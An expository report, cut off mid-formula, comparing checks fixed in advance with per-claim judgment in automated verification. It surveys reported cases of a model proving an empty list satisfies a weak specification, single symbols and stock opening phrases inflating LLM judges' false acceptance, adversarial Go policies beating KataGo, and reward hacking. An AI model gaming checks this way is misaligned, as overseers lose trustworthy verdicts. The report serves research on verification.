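# Judgment Fixed in Advance versus Judgment of Each Claim in Automated Verification

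## What it means to fix judgment in advance or to judge each claim

Automated verification is the use of computers to decide whether a piece of work is correct. For example, a programmer runs new code against a set of tests, or a mathematician gives a proof to a program that checks every step. People must first decide what the machine should accept. They can decide once, before any work arrives, or they (or an AI model standing in for them) can judge each piece of work individually. The choice matters more now that AI systems produce so much research. In mathematics, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), verification has become the bottleneck because AI can generate papers much faster than people can referee them.

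A *claim* is a statement put forward as true in a piece of research, such as that a theorem holds, a program works or a measured result has improved. A *check* is any procedure that accepts or rejects a claim. *Front-loaded judgment* is human judgment that people exercise once, when they design a check, and then apply mechanically to every claim through that check. *Per-claim judgment* is fresh judgment, by a person or a model, on each claim as it arrives.

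A check is *auditable* when people can find out what it accepts and whether that is what they intended. It is *adequate* when passing it is good evidence that the claim people care about is true. A check can have either property without the other. Anyone can read a ten-line checklist, but passing it may be worthless as evidence. An experienced referee's verdict may be excellent evidence even though nobody, including the referee, could write down exactly what the referee accepts. Both properties are hard to achieve when the check is applied to an AI researcher whose work the check's designers could not have produced and perhaps cannot follow.

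### Sound checks that accept the wrong thing

A *specification* is a written statement of what a result must satisfy to be accepted. A check is *sound* if it never accepts a claim that violates its specification, no matter who produced the claim. Soundness therefore appeals to people who expect to check claims from provers stronger than themselves. But it only guarantees that accepted claims meet the specification, which someone has to write.

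Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. A sound check correctly accepts the program, but the check is inadequate because passing it is no evidence that the program sorts anything. The usual remedy is to also require that the output be a permutation of the input, with the same elements occurring the same number of times. *Loop invariants* (2012) includes this condition in its specification of sorting.

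In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs of correctness. One task was to sort a list and remove duplicates. The specification required the result to be in ascending order, and required that a number appear in the result if and only if it both appears in the input and occurs exactly once in the result. The second condition doesn't force any number from the input into the result. An empty list satisfies it because both sides of the "if and only if" are false for every number. A model returned the empty list and proved that it met the specification, and the proof checker accepted the proof. The empty list fails a sample test in the same file, whose expected output was 0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand, they judged roughly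 9% of the specifications too weak.

Part of this weakness is measurable. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) calls a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every permitted input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. To show that a specification is weak, the paper gives a second program that also passes and an input for which the two programs return different outputs. One example program should compute how many rungs to add to a ladder, but its specification requires only a non-negative answer, so a program that always returns 0 passes. With a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462. An existing benchmark had labelled this specification strong.

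A specification's strength in this sense does not determine whether it is adequate. A request for any shortest route between two towns can have several correct answers, so its specification is weak but adequate. A specification that requires the input numbers in descending order is strong, but it is useless to someone who wanted the smallest number first. A machine can establish that only one output is possible, but a person still has to judge whether it is the one they wanted.

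Some papers apply "sound" to specifications, but with opposite meanings. *VerusEval* (2026) calls a specification sound if it accepts only correct outputs. *SpecRL* (2026) calls a specification sound if it covers everything the program can do, so even one that demands nothing would qualify. This report applies "sound" only to checks.

### Lean and its kernel

The proof checker that accepted the empty list was Lean, a programming language in which people and AI systems write theorems and proofs. Its core is the kernel, a small program that implements Lean's logic and checks finished proofs. Large, complicated software, including AI models, may help find a proof, but it doesn't need to be trustworthy because the proof must still pass the kernel's check. *What is the kernel?*, an online introduction, gives this as the reason for keeping the kernel small and adds that outside developers can write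 their own versions. Lean (2026) lists independent kernels written in Rust and in Lean itself, and explains that a disagreement between two kernels exposes bugs neither would catch alone. The Lean Kernel Arena runs such checkers on test proofs that they should accept or reject. Even a small kernel can have bugs, and a July 2026 release, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), fixed one that could let a malicious program get a proof of a false statement accepted.

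*Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, recommends a stricter routine for proofs from untrusted sources, including unreviewed AI output. Someone writes the theorem statement in a separate, trusted file. A tool named comparator then builds the submitted proof in isolation, replays it through one or more kernels, and confirms that it proves the trusted statement and not an altered version. The manual lists human error in the trusted statement among the remaining risks. The kernel checks whether the theorem has a valid proof, but not what the theorem means.

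### From game rules to peer review

Few checks are purely front-loaded or purely per-claim. It helps to put the common ones on a line.

Game rules are an extreme case of judgment fixed in advance. A completed Sudoku grid is correct if every row, column and block contains each digit once, and checking this requires no further judgment. Because the rules define what counts as a solution, there is no separate intention that they could fail to capture. Judgment is needed again only when someone treats success at the game as a sign of something else, such as general reasoning ability.

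A formal specification can be applied just as mechanically, but it represents something outside itself, such as a theorem as mathematicians understand it or what a customer wants from a program. Somebody must judge whether the formal text matches what it represents. One judgment covers every proof or program submitted against that text. But each new theorem needs its own statement, so somebody must judge each new statement even though the kernel is fixed in advance.

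Test suites settle less in advance. Each test fixes the correct behaviour for one input, and anyone relying on the suite must judge what passing implies about the rest. A function of two 32-bit integers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and a large suite might try a thousand. This is why tests can typically show the presence of bugs but not their absence, a familiar point that Bursuc and colleagues repeat. Tests are easier to audit, though. Anyone can see that 0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123 is a sorted list without duplicates, but spotting the flaw in the formal version takes some logic.

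Rubrics are written lists of criteria that a language model applies to each piece of work. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) describes how they are usually built. The rubric splits the verdict into K yes-or-no criteria, a model answers each one separately, and the score is the weighted sum of the answers, commonly with every weight equal to 1/K. With equal weights, a piece of work that meets four of five criteria scores 0.8. For a criterion such as a length limit, the rubric fixes nearly all of the judgment in advance. For "the tone is helpful", it fixes only the criterion, and the model must still judge whether each piece of work meets it.

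The effect appears in measurements. *CoSci*-style research plans are a fair test of it because some of their strengths can be checked and others are matters of taste.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) studies AI systems that draft plans for human researchers. Three experts rated each of 100 samples, and AI judges then rated the same samples. The judges agreed with the experts' majority 78 to 84% of the time on whether a plan addressed its stated requirements, but only 50 to 66% of the time on whether it was clear how to execute the plan. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that changing the judge changed what a model learned in training, even when the rubric stayed the same. Auditing a rubric's text therefore covers only part of the check. *CSPF* (2026) traces a rubric's reliability both to what the criteria cover and to how the judge model interprets them.

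Peer review is at the per-claim end. A referee receives a paper and some general instructions, and works out what correctness or importance means for that paper. Referees also draw on earlier judgment from their training and the habits of their field, but most of it is unwritten. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that an author structures an argument once, while each person who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it themselves.

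### Moving work to the front

A task's place on this line can change, as the AI researcher Jason Wei described in a 2025 essay, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Wei observes that some tasks, such as Sudoku, are much easier to verify than to solve, while others are harder to verify. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but testing whether it is healthy would take years. People can make verification easier by doing some of the work beforehand. With an answer key, checking the final answer to a competition problem is trivial. Without one, *Rethinking Verifiability* argues, checking the answer is almost as hard as solving the problem. Reading code for errors is tedious, but test cases with ample coverage make the check quick. Sometimes preparation helps only a little. A list of famous Dutch footballers speeds up checking answers to "name a Dutch soccer player",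 but a correct answer may not be on the list.

Wei goes on to propose that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and breaks verifiability into five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees what a good solution is.
2. Verifying a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through verification at once.
4. The verdict tracks the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
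5. Solutions can be ranked by degree, beyond a plain pass or fail.

The fourth condition is close to adequacy. Speed and scale concern the resources that checking takes, and the ranking condition concerns how much a model can learn from each attempt. None of the five conditions requires that people be able to find out what the check accepts. The omission is understandable because Wei's list describes what makes training work, but it means that a task can score well on the list even if nobody has audited its check.

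### What fixing judgment costs

Lawyers have faced the same choice for much longer. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving unreasonably fast is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) analysed the difference as one of timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while an adjudicator decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules typically take more work to create, while standards tend to take more work to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the adjudicator. People who can easily learn what a rule requires are also more likely to conform to it. This is a benefit in law but a mixed one in research, where a researcher may try to satisfy the wording of a check rather than its purpose.

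Kaplow also separates when judgments are made from how complex the rules are, and this distinction applies well to automated verification. A rubric with forty detailed criteria can leave far more to judgment than the short rules of Sudoku, so length and detail don't show how much the designers have settled in advance.

The cost side reduces to a line of algebra. Let F be the cost of designing a check, c the cost of running it on one claim, and j the cost of having someone judge one claim. For n claims, the fixed check costs F + cn and per-claim judgment costs jn. If j is larger than c, the two are equal at

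n = F / (j − c).

Suppose a fixed check costs $30,000 up front (F) and $1 per claim (c), while judging a claim individually costs $301 (j). The break-even point is 30,000/300, or 100 claims. For ten claims the fixed check costs more, at $30,010 against $3,010. For 10,000 claims it costs $40,000, while judging them all costs just over $3 million.

AI can strengthen or weaken the case for a fixed check. It raises n, which favours the fixed check. It may also raise j, because a person who verifies an AI's work has to reconstruct the reasoning behind it, and *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that this cost grows with the depth of inference in the work. At j = $3,001, the break-even point drops to 10 claims. But if a model can judge each claim for $4, the break-even point rises to 10,000 claims, and the economic case for designing a check in advance becomes much weaker.

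The formula leaves out the cost of errors. Let L be the loss from accepting one false claim, and let e be the share of claims that the fixed check wrongly accepts minus the share that judges wrongly accept. The denominator then becomes j − c − eL. With the original figures, an e of 2 percentage points and an L of $10,000 raise break-even from 100 claims to 300. With the same e and an L of $15,000, the denominator is zero and the fixed check never pays for itself. If judges wrongly accept more claims than the fixed check does, e is negative and break-even falls below 100 claims. Wrongly rejected claims also have a cost, which would need a separate term.

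Repair costs belong in F, the numerator of the break-even calculation. Two redesigns at $15,000 each double F, which raises break-even in the $10,000 case from 300 claims to 600.

Even this version treats errors as separate events, each with its own cost, but in a fixed check they tend to share a cause. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) stresses that verification takes little work only once the specification exists, and that any weakness in an answer key, rubric or test suite carries through to everything downstream. Losses can also compound when later work builds on earlier results. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes how a weak verifier ruins a long automated run as false lemmas accumulate among the accepted ones. Once a fixed check is repaired, though, re-testing 10,000 old claims costs $10,000 in the example, against $3 million for judging them all again. But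 someone must first notice the fault, and a sound check with a bad specification produces no error message.

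## The case that a fixed check can outlast the people who wrote it

Defenders of fixed checks accept that a sound check can enforce a bad specification without anyone noticing, but they think the specification is at least the right place for the difficulty to be. Soundness is a property of the check, so the skill of whoever produced the claim doesn't matter. A verifier written decades ago can check a proof from a machine built this year, and nobody has to understand how the machine found it. On this view, people don't need to keep up with AI researchers as long as they can specify what they want and get the check right once.

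### Provers with unlimited power

Computer scientists gave this idea an exact form in the 1980s. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, described a conversation between two machines. A prover tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true. The verifier has limited time, which may grow only as a fixed power of the statement's length, while the prover has unlimited computing power. The verifier can also toss coins and keep the results secret. Let n be the length of the statement and k any positive number. An interactive proof system must meet two conditions for all sufficiently long statements:

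- If the statement is true, the verifier accepts the intended prover's case with probability at least 1 − 1/nᵏ.
- If the statement is false, the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/nᵏ, whatever prover it faces.

The second condition is soundness, relaxed to allow a tiny chance of error. The verifier is fixed first, and the condition must then hold for every prover anyone could ever build. As Goldwasser and colleagues note, the verifier doesn't need to trust the prover or know its program, only to trust its own coin tosses. Repeating the conversation and taking a majority vote reduces the chance of error to below 1/2ⁿ. The first condition is needed because a verifier that rejects everything is perfectly sound but useless.

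One of the paper's examples shows why unlimited computing power doesn't help a cheating prover. A number y is a square modulo x if the square of some whole number leaves remainder y when divided by x. The squares modulo 7 are 1, 2 and 4 (leaving out 0). For a large x with unknown factors, nobody knows a fast general way to tell squares from non-squares. Suppose a prover claims that y is not a square. The verifier picks a random number z that shares no factor with x and secretly tosses a coin. On heads it sends z² modulo x, and on tails z² × y modulo x. The prover must say how the coin landed.

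If y is a non-square, so is z² × y, and a powerful prover can always tell the two messages apart. With x = 7, y = 3 and z = 2, the messages are 4, which is a square, and 5, which isn't. But if the prover is lying and y is a square, both messages are random squares, and no amount of computing can recover the coin toss from the message. The prover then has to guess, and the probability of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is less than one in a million.

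Many checks need neither randomness nor interaction, because the prover can supply a *certificate*, an object that makes the claim quick to check. The standard example is a large number's factors. Cook, in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, imagines multiplying two 1000-digit primes. Recovering them from the product is practically impossible, but confirming a proposed answer takes a split second. Similarly, someone who claims that 8,051 is not prime can offer 83 and 97, and anyone can multiply them. The check works the same way whether the factors came from a supercomputer or a lucky guess. Even this check needs a careful specification. It must require both factors to be greater than 1, because 1 × 8,051 also gives the right product.

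Certificates also exist for some claims that a number is prime and for the best solutions to some optimisation problems. Cook adds that it is typically harder to certify that a problem has no solution.

The guarantee has limits that matter for a check meant to last. Cryptographers also use systems called arguments, which are sound only against provers with limited computing power, so a stronger prover could defeat one even if nobody changed it. Software that implements a sound procedure can also have bugs, like the one Lean's developers fixed in its kernel in July 2026, and a clever enough prover might find such a bug before the developers do.

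### Short statements and long proofs

Lean treats a formal proof as a certificate for its kernel to check. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) notes that the kernel applies the same rules whether a person or an AI agent wrote the proof. This suits language models, which are good at proposing plausible proofs, according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026).

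People still have to check what the proof is a proof of. Defenders of formal methods argue that this is a much smaller job. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, uses Fermat's Last Theorem, whose proof takes hundreds of pages that most people could never audit. The statement fits on two lines of Lean:

```
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c)
    (hn : 2 < n) : a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
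```

Fermat's Last Theorem states that for natural numbers a, b and c greater than 0, and any power n greater than 2, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. A reader can check whether each condition is needed. For example, a must be positive because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Miranda says this kind of checking takes dramatically less effort than checking a proof. People need to understand the statement, its definitions and its assumptions, but can leave checking the proof to the kernel.

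Miranda's argument gets stronger as provers improve. In May 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Miranda admits not understanding the construction well enough to comment on the mathematics, and expects informal expert review to fall behind as more such arguments arrive. A formal statement would at least reduce the experts' task to confirming that it expresses the theorem they meant.

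Some projects already divide the work this way. On *Prove2Me* (2026), a platform for formalizing mathematics, people audit a project's main theorem, its definitions and a few milestone results before AI agents start work. The agents can then add any number of intermediate results, which nobody audits. Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, took a similar approach in engineering. In five weeks, one researcher with consumer AI subscriptions directed a small group of agents that produced application code, a verified compiler and a processor design sent for manufacture. Hickey reserved human attention for statements, designs and rulings, and no human reviewed any of the proofs.

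The share of checking left to people depends on the subject. *Lean Atlas* (2026) presents a tool that selects the items a person must read to confirm that a theorem means what it should. For the main theorem of a project on Brownian motion, a mathematical model of random movement, it selected 14 of 227 items. In three projects that consisted mostly of proofs, the tool cut the reading by 94 to 99% on average. The reduction was 59.8% for six milestone theorems from a project on Fermat's Last Theorem. It was only 27.3% for XMSS, a digital signature scheme whose formalization consists largely of definitions, so people still had to read almost three-quarters of the items.

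The Fermat figure qualifies Miranda's example. The final theorem can be stated using only whole-number arithmetic, but the milestones presumably need more elaborate definitions, which someone also has to check. The argument from size is therefore strongest when an AI answers an old question in settled vocabulary. When an AI develops a new theory, it also writes new definitions, and each one the result depends on makes the audit longer. Whether people can reliably do even the short audit is a separate question.

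### Games between players stronger than the referee

In chess, as in Sudoku, the rules define success, so no one even has to audit the statement. The rules of chess predate computers and still settle games between programs far stronger than any person. An arbiter only needs to confirm that the moves were legal and that the final position is checkmate, which doesn't require understanding why any move was played.

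A recent example comes from Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to control more of the board. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo, the strongest Go program. Shin started with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points, because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", as Son reported in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. KataGo's second move in the first game was so unusual that it made a month of Shin's preparation useless, although Shin thought the move might have been a one-point mistake. Shin lost that game but won the next two, the last by 11.5 points, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026).

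A panel of experts would have struggled to mark KataGo's moves one by one, since the second move surprised the best human player. Counting the final score of a Go game is far easier, though someone must first decide which stones to count.

### Which stones are dead

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Late in a game, some stones still on the board can't be saved by their owner, and players call these dead. Although the game has fixed rules, players identify dead stones by per-claim judgment. After both players pass, they usually agree which stones are dead, remove them and then count. If they can't agree, they play on or ask a referee.

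Scoring Go is awkward for computers, so programs often use the Tromp–Taylor rules, which score the board mechanically. A player gets a point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty intersection from which paths of empty intersections lead only to their colour. According to *The game of Go*, the aim was to keep the logic simple while staying close to how people play. The rules don't remove dead stones, so a player who wants them gone has to capture them before the game ends.

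Tromp–Taylor scoring can reverse the result two people would agree on. Suppose Black controls 90 points in a corner of the 361-point board. White has 75 stones surrounding everything else, and inside White's area are 166 empty points and 30 black stones that cannot avoid capture. Two people would remove the 30 stones and score the game 271 to 90 for White. Under Tromp–Taylor, the 30 stones stay on the board and count for Black, while the 166 empty points count for neither player because they connect to stones of both colours. Black wins 120 to 75, and the usual bonus of 6.5 points for White doesn't change the outcome.

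Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo. The program's strategy was roughly to take a corner, scatter weak stones through KataGo's area and wait for KataGo to pass. It then passed too, which ended the game. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without searching ahead, which is about as strong as a top-100 European player. The attacking program loses to amateurs, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

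Go players were unimpressed by the attack. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS* (2022), a discussion on the Online-Go forum, one objected that the researchers had beaten "the server, or the ruleset" rather than KataGo. A program that captured every dead stone before passing would also be tedious to play against. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* suggested congratulating KataGo for playing the game people care about, even though that meant losing the technical one. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who later became a co-author of the paper, suspected in a Reddit thread started by xutw21 that the attack targeted the interpretation of the rules more than the model. Even the researchers concede on their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, that KataGo was "in a way" right to expect a win, since it could easily have captured most of the stones.

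Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had lost the game it was trained to play. Its training included these rules, and the researchers had turned off the optional features that make it pass early for human opponents. Some critics pointed to an exception in the training rules, under which a player needn't capture dead stones in completely safe territory. But the territory in the published games wasn't completely safe by that definition, and one critic who had relied on the exception withdrew the objection. The best evidence for the researchers is that when KataGo searches a little further, it calculates that two passes would lose the game and plays on, so the error was in its initial judgment and not in the rules it had learned.

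Extra search also limits the attack's success. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (Wang, 2022), the first version of the work, reported winning over 80% of games against KataGo with enough search to be near-superhuman. But according to the LessWrong thread, KataGo's creator could not reproduce the early passes with even a tiny amount of search. The researchers now say on their website that the attack stops working once KataGo can search even a little.

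The researchers have the better argument about whether KataGo lost, but the Go players were right that a Tromp–Taylor win is not always a win at Go. Both sides could work out the Tromp–Taylor score, and they disagreed about whether it settled who had won at Go. The Tromp–Taylor rules are a mechanical substitute for an older game in which players settle the hard part of scoring by agreement. The two normally give the same winner because normal opponents don't build a strategy around the exceptions. Chess is a clearer example than Go because its rules don't stand in for an older game in this way.

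### A win that didn't depend on scoring

Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo so that it could pass only when passing could no longer affect the result. The first attack lost all 1,000 games against this version. The researchers then trained a new attacker, which exploited a different weakness. The new attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

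A captured group comes off the board under any rules, so the new attack didn't depend on how the game was scored. The attacker won 95.7% of 1,052 games against the modified KataGo and 97.3% of 1,000 against the original, both at 4,096 visits. Visits measure how much a program searches before each move, and at this setting KataGo is much stronger than the best people. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Pelrine learned the trick from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time, and once won after giving it nine handicap stones. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, where players had dismissed the first attack, one called the new one "a redemption story" and another reproduced it under Japanese rules.

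KataGo's developers started adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. This stopped the original attacker, but not retrained ones. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences and beat all of them. Against a May 2024 KataGo with far more of this training, a new ring attack won 56% of games at 65,536 visits. Nine rounds of alternately training attacker and defender produced a KataGo that beat its earlier opponents, but a new attacker trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits. Switching to a different type of neural network didn't remove the weakness either.

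Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that exploits the rule, used in most versions of Go, against repeating an earlier board position. The attacker gets KataGo to give up two stones as if it could take one back, but the rule blocks the recapture. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, although KataGo had trained with the rule and its network receives a signal marking the moves the rule forbids.

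In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still listed attacks on KataGo among the imperfections of programs trained this way. Seven months later, Shin won with a head start and took the deciding game through calm territorial play.

### Where the guarantee stops

The rules of Go still identified the winner of each game correctly, including games between two programs that few people could have followed. People went wrong when they concluded from KataGo's record that a program which beats every professional must be hard to beat. KataGo beats professionals, the attacking program beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the attacking program. A list of wins establishes who won those games, but it is much weaker evidence of how the winner will do against a new kind of opponent.

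Most research claims are of the weaker sort. A theorem with a faithful formal statement comes close to chess, because a valid proof is all anyone could ask for. No rules define success for a claim that a training method makes AI models more honest, so researchers have to choose a measurement to represent honesty, and a benchmark settles only which model scored higher.

Miranda is more hopeful, and suspects that most of what people care about, even love, could be expressed mathematically in a rich enough language. That would help less than it seems to, because somebody would still have to write the specification, and Miranda thinks that knowing what we want may be the one part of the work we can't hand over. Miranda also considers a mistake in the specification serious, calling a wrong statement with a valid proof "worse than no proof at all".

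## The case that fixed checks wear out under stronger researchers

Critics of fixed checks argue that whoever writes a test suite or a scoring rule has to guess how work will go wrong, and bases those guesses on the researchers they know. Programmers often forget about empty lists, so a careful tester tries one. But few testers guard against a program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers, because few programmers would submit one. A stronger researcher tries more things, including some the designers never pictured, and a few of those will pass for the wrong reason. On this view, a check's adequacy depends on who submits the claim, even though its soundness doesn't. For example, Tromp–Taylor scoring normally gave the same winner as human Go players would, until Wang and colleagues trained a program to exploit the exceptions.

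### Trying until something passes

Suppose a check wrongly accepts 1% of bad attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that it rejects k bad attempts in a row is 0.99ᵏ, so the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99ᵏ. For 10 attempts this is a little under 10%. For 150 attempts it is

1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78.

A person may give up after ten failures, but an AI agent can easily make 150 attempts. Persistence is useless only if the rate of false acceptance is zero or extremely small. Interactive proofs can make the rate small enough. If the chance of error is 1/2¹⁰⁰, the chance that any of a billion attempts to prove a false statement succeeds is less than 1 in 10²⁰.

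The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but they may not be. A researcher who keeps making the same mistake gets no benefit from 150 attempts, while one who learns from each rejection does better than the formula predicts.

Real checks often wrongly accept far more than 1% of incorrect answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic verifiers, reports that one language model wrongly accepted 33.6% of incorrect answers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. At that rate, there is an 81% chance that at least one of four bad attempts will be accepted. In another test, a specialised model wrongly accepted only 2.0% but rejected 39.2% of correct answers. These rates describe ordinary mistakes, and a researcher who looks for a trick can get bad answers accepted more often. Single symbols and stock opening phrases raised the average rate of false acceptance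 to 80.6% for the model Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o.

Repeated attempts also affect what a pass is worth. Let g be the share of attempts that are good, and suppose the check accepts all of those and a share f of the bad ones. The share of accepted attempts that are good is then

g / (g + f(1 − g)).

With f at 1%, 99% of passes are good if half of the attempts are good, about 50% if one in a hundred is, and only 9% if one in a thousand is. The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula, so a bigger budget produces more passes without making any of them more trustworthy. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, make this point about AI models that keep generating programs until one passes its tests. They exempt proof checkers, which have no false acceptances.

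Their experiment, though, fits poorly with the critics' case. They had models solve short programming tasks, used the standard tests as the check, and then ran a much larger hidden set of tests to see which programs really worked. Weaker models produced false passes at a higher rate than stronger ones. The formula suggests that this is because a better programmer has a higher g. A more capable researcher can therefore make a fixed check more reliable, provided the problems stay the same and the researcher is honestly trying to solve them.

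People usually give stronger researchers harder problems, which lowers g again, and on an open research question g may be tiny for everyone. Stroebl and colleagues also found that tasks needing more attempts were more prone to false passes. When they penalized each false pass, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with free computing.

### Picking the highest score

Many checks give a score, and researchers keep the candidate that scores highest. The score is usually a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing people care about. Suppose a candidate's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow the same normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero. If the winner scores 6, its expected quality is 3, because quality and error are distributed identically and so each contributes half the score on average.

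More generally, if quality has variance q and error has variance r, the expected quality of a candidate with score s is

s × q / (q + r).

When the error has four times the variance of quality, only a fifth of the winning score reflects quality. This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, the observation that optimising a proxy tends to produce results nobody wanted. It is mild because quality still rises with the score, though more slowly. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also finds only a weak effect when errors are normally distributed.

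Errors may instead have a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. The highest scores then come mostly from enormous errors. For errors that follow a power law, a common type of heavy tail, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* shows that quality can fall as the score rises.

A rare bug in the scoring has a similar effect. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents competing in data-science contests. Some agents wrote evaluation code with bugs that produced perfect scores, which ruined the rest of the search. Suppose one candidate in a thousand triggers such a bug regardless of its quality, and the scoring is otherwise exact. The table gives the winner's expected quality, in standard deviations above the average candidate, for this case and for the equal normal errors above.

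| Candidates tried | Normal errors | Rare bug |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

With normal errors, more searching always helps. With the bug, a search of 100 candidates beats a search of 10, but by 10,000 the winner has almost certainly triggered the bug and is no better than average. A designer who tested this scoring rule on 100 candidates would have had a 90% chance of missing the bug, and would have concluded that the rule worked better than the noisy rule.

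In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined how heavy the tails are in the errors of reward models, which are AI models trained to predict human ratings and then used to score other models in training. Trainers usually penalise the model being trained for straying too far from its original behaviour. Relaxing this penalty allows true usefulness to grow without limit if the errors are light-tailed, but if they are heavy-tailed, some behaviour earns an arbitrarily high reward and is no more useful than the original. Encouragingly, the reward models they measured were consistent with light tails, though they warn that heavy tails are common in real applications and that future reward signals may have them.

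All of this assumes that error is unrelated to quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a case without this assumption in which a lighter tail makes the outcome worse, so measuring the tail isn't enough to show that a proxy is safe. The assumption is least plausible when a researcher looks for flaws, because they are choosing candidates for their errors.

### When nobody can game a proxy

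Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe no matter how anyone optimises it. They studied reinforcement learning, where an AI system takes actions and receives numerical rewards. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation, and its value is its expected total reward, often with later rewards counting for less. A proxy and a true goal are *hackable* on a set of policies if switching from one policy to another can raise the value under the proxy while lowering it under the goal.

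One of their examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

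The two-room proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. Under the proxy, the first is worth 1 and the second 0.9, but to the owner they are worth 1 and 1.9.

The main theorem generalises this. It assumes that:

- there are finitely many situations and actions, with at least two actions, and every situation is reachable;
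- the reward depends on the current situation and action, and not on the earlier history;
- the set of policies contains an *open set*, which means roughly that it includes some policy together with every slight adjustment to its probabilities.

Under these conditions, if a proxy and a goal are unhackable and neither gives every policy the same value, they rank all the policies in the set identically. A proxy that simplifies the goal, even by treating two unequal policies as tied, therefore either gives every policy the same value or can be gamed.

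A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so each reward function is like an evenly sloping hillside over the space of those frequencies. If two hillsides slope in different directions, some step goes up one and down the other, and the open set guarantees room for that step. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy doesn't prevent this, because the set of nearly optimal policies also contains an open set.

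Finite sets of policies are different, as the two-room proxy shows. Skalse and colleagues proved that any finite set with at least two distinct patterns of behaviour has a non-constant, unhackable proxy that ranks policies differently from the goal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this second theorem also requires that the policies' action frequencies not all lie on a single line.

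The theorem gives the critics limited support, because it proves that a bad step exists but not that anyone will take it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability arguably too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if a search for high scores would never reach any of the policies it misranks. The result also doesn't count against a check that ranks everything as the goal does, as a faithful formal statement of a theorem does. But it does imply that when a score measures only part of the goal, designers usually can't make it safe by simplifying it more carefully, so they have to limit what the researcher can do or how hard it optimises.

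### Asking the same test set again

A *held-out test* is a set of examples kept from the researcher and used to check whether an improvement carries over to new cases. In textbooks the researcher uses it only once, but in practice people run it repeatedly and change their models in response.

Let the test contain n examples, and let a query be any request for an average over them, such as a model's accuracy. If a researcher fixes m queries before seeing any answers, a standard bound says that with 95% probability every answer is within

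√(ln(40m) / 2n)

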